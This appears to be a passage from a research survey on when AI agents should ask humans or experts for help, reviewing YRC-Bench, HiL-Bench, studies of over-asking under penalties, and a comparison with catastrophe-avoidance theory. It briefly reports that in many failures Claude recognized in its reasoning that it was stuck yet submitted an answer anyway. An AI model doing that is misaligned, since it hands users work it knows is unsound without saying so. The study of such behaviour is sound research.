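*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods and 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five robot tasks. The agent must learn when to ask without ever practising with the expert. The journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls this condition unsupervised.

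The benchmark deducts reward for help instead of limiting it. The penalty for each step with help is a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step, so an agent that always asks earns about nothing at α = 1. A method's score combines its results at six values of α. The score therefore measures the overall trade-off between reward and help, but not how much reward an agent earns when it gets help on a given share of steps.

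Since the expert is absent during training, Danesh and colleagues simulate the test. A less trained copy of the agent plays the beginner, and the agent itself plays the expert. They use this simulation to choose the threshold for each asking rule and the probability for random asking.

No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated rules in several. Confidence rules did better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19, although Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun study. A rule that works in one environment may therefore not work in another.

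Danesh and colleagues also looked for the cause of the poor results. Choosing thresholds under the true test conditions made little difference in most environments, but replacing the rule with a neural network trained on the test environment helped a lot in 10 environments. So the rules' main weakness was their simplicity, since most compare a single score with a threshold. In 15 environments, such a network did better when it saw the raw observation than when it saw only the agent's internal state.

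### Language models

A language-model agent asks its questions in words, so it has to work out what to ask as well as when. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could question a person simulated by another language model, which supplied a missing piece only if a question was about it. Most of the gaps become apparent only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description.

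The next table gives the results for database tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The last column is a rough minimum, calculated from the other figures and the benchmark's average of 3.8 gaps per task.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it has to ask | Gaps resolved | Useful questions | Questions per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 1.0 |
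| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 4.3 |

The models solved 67 to 85 percent of the programming tasks with full information and 1 to 9 percent when they had to ask. In 45 percent of one category of Claude's failures, the model recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The models tested date from early 2026 and are no longer the strongest.

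The benchmark lowers a model's score for useless questions instead of capping the number of questions. It also has no natural equivalent of random asking, because a question on a random topic would almost never be about a gap.

Training can improve this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa.

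The opposite error is asking for help when it isn't worth the penalty. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested seven models that could consult an expert but lost points for doing so. With a penalty of 0.8 points, the paper's baseline would never ask, but the models asked on 20 to 96 percent of questions. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1.5 points lowered the rate for one model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, only from 62 to 56 percent. All seven models asked more often when they were less confident, but they still asked far too often given the penalty.

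A budget can also limit the length of the answers. In *Learning to Ask* (2026), a small language model learns when to consult a larger one and what to request. It calls the larger model more often on harder problems. It mostly asks for short answers when the budget is tight, and for particular solution steps, explanations or code when the budget is larger. At the largest budget, 16,384 tokens, its instructions are nearly the same for every problem.

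*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares policies for using a person's limited attention, including one that always asks and one that searches once for the missing information before asking. In a case study on choosing suppliers, agents running GPT-6.1 Sol carried out every step correctly. The differences in cost therefore came from the policies, and the case study provides little evidence about how agents behave when they fail to notice that information is missing.

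### Comparison with the theory

None of these experiments runs the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues. Deep SVDD measures the distance to one central point, whereas their agent looks for the nearest case in which the mentor took the proposed action. Their rule might do better, but not if it measured distance in a representation that leaves out the coin. The rule trained on the test screens shows that the necessary information was available, but the agents lacked a way to tell, without training on the test levels, that the coin's position mattered.

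The experiments also provide little evidence of how quickly the benefit of extra questions falls. The theoretical curve depends on answers that prevent later mistakes. In CoinRun and the 19 environments, the agent doesn't learn from the mentor's answers, so a question can improve the current step and its consequences, but the agent will need just as much help in the next level. Xie and colleagues trained an agent that does learn from its helper, and its requests level off, but they measured this over a few million training steps on each task, not across a range of horizons.

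In HiL-Bench, the returns from asking can even rise at first, because the agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If a task has four gaps and the agent resolves each one independently with probability 60 percent, it resolves all of them 13 percent of the time. This rises to 41 percent if the probability for each gap is 80 percent, and to 81 percent if it is 95 percent. The chance of survival in the catastrophe model is also a product of this kind. But more questions help only if they are the right ones. Gemini asked roughly two more questions per task than Claude and solved slightly fewer tasks.

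None of the studies described here tests failures that are both rare and irreversible. Saunders and colleagues come closest, because they count individual catastrophes instead of averaging rewards. But their untrained agents attempted catastrophic actions often enough to supply the Blocker with examples, and the game could always restart. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a helper reverses each failure. The other experiments measure average reward, scores or the share of tasks solved.

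A direct test would need about 300 complete runs without a catastrophe to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk of catastrophe in a run is below 1 percent. With a million rounds and 10,000 questions per run, that comes to 300 million rounds and 3 million questions. A simulated mentor like those in CoinRun could answer that many questions, but a human could not.
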